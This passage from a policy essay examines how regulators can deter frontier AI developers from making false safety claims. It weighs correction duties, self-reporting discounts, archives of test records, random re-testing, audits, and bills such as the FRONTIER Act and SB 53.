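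A duty to correct would also stop a developer from escaping a fine by staying silent until the time limit expires. If the law made leaving a known error uncorrected a continuing offence, the AI Act's five-year period would not start until the developer corrected it. Merging companies already have to tell the Commission promptly about material changes to the facts in their notification.

The law could limit the duty to facts that contradict a conclusion in the earlier document. Otherwise, developers could reasonably object that their models change every week and that they would spend their time filing updates. A developer would have to issue a correction if a score crossed its own danger threshold, but not if the score merely rose from 41% to 43%. The FRONTIER Act contains a narrow version of this duty, under which an auditor would have seven days to tell the government after concluding that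 certain statements by the developer were no longer accurate.

Developers also need a reason to report their own violations, and rules modelled on EU merger law would give them little. General Electric corrected its notification within two weeks and got no credit for it. The US Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it within 21 days and fix it promptly. It can still take back whatever they gained from the violation.

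The discount for confessing has to be large if discovery is unlikely. With a 10% chance of discovery, a developer that stays silent pays a tenth of the fine on average, so confessing makes financial sense only if the discount is at least 90%. Even a full waiver would not persuade a developer that expected the correction to delay its main product.

A generous discount for confessing could encourage developers to lie first and confess once the truth no longer matters. The regulator can reduce this risk by taking back what the developer gained from the lie, as the Environmental Protection Agency does, and by refusing any discount once officials or outsiders have started asking questions.

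The same business groups asked California for a similar-sounding "right to cure" of at least 60 days. If this period began when the state discovered the violation, it would largely defeat the purpose of the penalty. A developer could lie, wait to be caught, correct the statement and pay nothing. A right to cure makes sense for late forms and wrong dates, but not for safety claims that the developer profits from.

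### Test records

Officials can check a test result only if the developer has kept what produced it. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 99% of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick it into ignoring its rules. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), an outsider would need these items to check the claim:

- the set of jailbreaks
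- the written principles used to train the model
- the scoring rules
- the exact version of the model

Developers typically publish neither the jailbreaks nor the scoring rules. They have a good reason to withhold the jailbreaks, since other people could use them. A confidential archive that only the regulator can open would let the regulator see the jailbreaks without making them public.

The archive should also include failed and abandoned runs, because developers can mislead officials by leaving them out. To let the regulator detect later changes, the developer's computers could automatically send it a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents. However, it does not prevent a developer from running a test on a computer outside the system.

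American accounting rules are a useful precedent for requiring developers to keep records. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron, the US government required auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers for seven years. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers and their auditors to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. In the EU, the Commission may have up to ten years to impose a fine, so a developer subject to the same five-year minimum could lawfully delete the evidence halfway through that period if nobody had asked for it.

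The main danger is that an archive of old models, some without safeguards, would attract thieves. Developers should therefore keep the models, encrypted, and send the regulator only their fingerprints. A duty to keep records may also lead staff to write less down. Automatic logs reduce that problem for test results, but not for discussions about what the results mean.

### Random checks

In Gujarat, pollution auditors became far more honest when, among other changes, they knew that someone would re-check a random fifth of their readings. An AI regulator could similarly repeat a random sample of each developer's tests.

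Suppose a developer's report contains 40 test results, and the regulator repeats eight of the tests, chosen at random. If one result is false, the regulator has a 20% chance of picking it. If three are false, it has a 50% chance of picking at least one. With a 20% chance of detection, the AI Act's maximum fine of €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would deter lies worth up to €75 million. Random checks would therefore not deter the most profitable lies, but the regulator could check results close to a danger threshold more often.

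Repeating tests cannot reveal a test that the developer left out. To find one, officials could pick five random weeks of the year, demand the records of every test the developer ran in those weeks, and compare them with the developer's list. They would have about a 10% chance of finding a single hidden run. If the developer had worked on a hidden test in ten different weeks, they would have a 67% chance of finding some trace of it.

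The best objection to re-testing is that two honest teams often get different scores. Officials should therefore begin by running the developer's own test, with its own settings, on the archived version of the model. The result should match, apart from chance variation, and a mismatch suggests a false report. Officials can then test the model with better tools to see whether the developer tried hard enough, though a higher score may show only that the officials were more skilful.

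Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but it would not have to choose cases at random. The AI Office might have trouble justifying a purely random evaluation, because the AI Act requires a specific reason for an evaluation.

### Reopening decisions

The Commission can already reopen AI Act proceedings that it closed on the basis of false information. This power matters less than it does in merger control, because the AI Office does not approve models and so has few decisions to reopen. The office could make the power more useful by listing the facts it relied on whenever it closes a case. A developer that objected to the uncertainty of a possible reopening could avoid that uncertainty by making sure the listed facts were true.

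### How harsh penalties could backfire

Heavy fines could make developers' documents less useful. An engineer might write, "We think the filter is weak against long conversations." A lawyer worried about a fine might change this to "The company is not aware of any systematic failure." Regulators can limit this by asking for specific results rather than general assurances, and by stating that they will not punish a sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong.

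Developers might also send everything they have and leave officials to find the important parts. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that most people cannot use the large amount of information that disclosure laws produce. The European Commission's 50-page limit on replies to its preliminary findings only partly prevents developers from sending too much, because proportionate supporting evidence does not count towards the limit. The AI Office could also ask each developer for a one-page list of the results that most strongly contradict its conclusions.

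A third risk is that developers publish less. California's ban covers statements to any audience, so a developer that publishes a detailed risk report takes a legal risk that a silent competitor avoids. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that thorough documentation protects responsible developers, because it helps them show in court that they took reasonable care. This is only partly convincing, because detailed documents can also help the other side. For example, OpenAI's admission about its internal monitoring may help California in its lawsuit.

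A better solution is to make the most important disclosures compulsory, so a developer gains little by staying silent. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly for this reason. It told legislators that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Developers could still avoid tests that might produce bad news, so regulators would also have to require certain tests.

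### The right not to incriminate oneself

A developer might object that a duty to answer truthfully forces it to help prove its own guilt. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to state facts and hand over documents, even if they can be used against it, but may not force it to admit that it broke the law. The AI Office could therefore ask which employees used a model without its filter in March, but probably could not make the company explain why it had failed in its duty to reduce risk.

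In the United States, companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, although individuals do. The Supreme Court held in *Brogan v. United States* (1998) that even an individual's right to stay silent does not include a right to lie.

The conflict therefore mainly concerns compulsory statements by people who could go to prison. An executive who must personally certify a report might have to choose between confessing to a crime and committing another by signing a false statement. EU law also lets individuals refuse to answer if their answers could expose them to criminal or similarly severe penalties. Lawmakers could let an executive in this position decline to sign but still require the company to find someone else who can supply the facts. The refusal would also usefully alert the regulator to a possible problem.

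### Testing and audit as alternatives

Governments could instead test the models themselves. PYMNTS reports that the Trump administration announced plans in 2026 to expand federal testing of advanced models before their public release. Testing reduces the need to trust a developer's claims about what a model can do. But officials cannot learn from testing how the company protects its models or makes decisions. They also still need the developer to tell them which models exist and to provide the real model for testing.

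Independent auditors can examine the company as well as the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. They recommend level one, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level four, and levels three and four aren't feasible yet. Until they are, auditors will depend partly on what developers tell them.

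The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The government could revoke the auditor's licence if the auditor had approved a model that proved inadequately protected.

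However, the developer would still choose its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The bill would also protect auditors from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless the victims could prove wilful misconduct, which gives auditors less reason to be careful. A federal watchdog would review the auditors' independence every year. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong welcomes this review as a lesson learned from finance. Brundage and colleagues go further and call for a body to supervise the auditors and for urgent work on other ways to pay them.

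| Approach | What it does best | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fine with records, corrections and random checks | Punishes false claims on any subject, including internal use | Lies that leave no record, and lies worth more than the fine |
| Direct government testing | Measures what a model can do | Security, internal use and management decisions; shortage of expert staff |
| Independent audit | Examines the whole company | Auditors who want to keep their client; deception that current methods cannot detect |

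Developers and safety advocates disagree about how much outside control developers should accept. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Anthropic has promised to revise part of the draft.

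The fine would still be needed alongside testing and audits, because a developer could also lie to the testers and auditors. For this reason, American securities rules forbid executives to mislead their company's accountants. The FRONTIER Act would penalise developers that withhold records from their auditor, but its rules on independent verification do not expressly forbid lying to the auditor.
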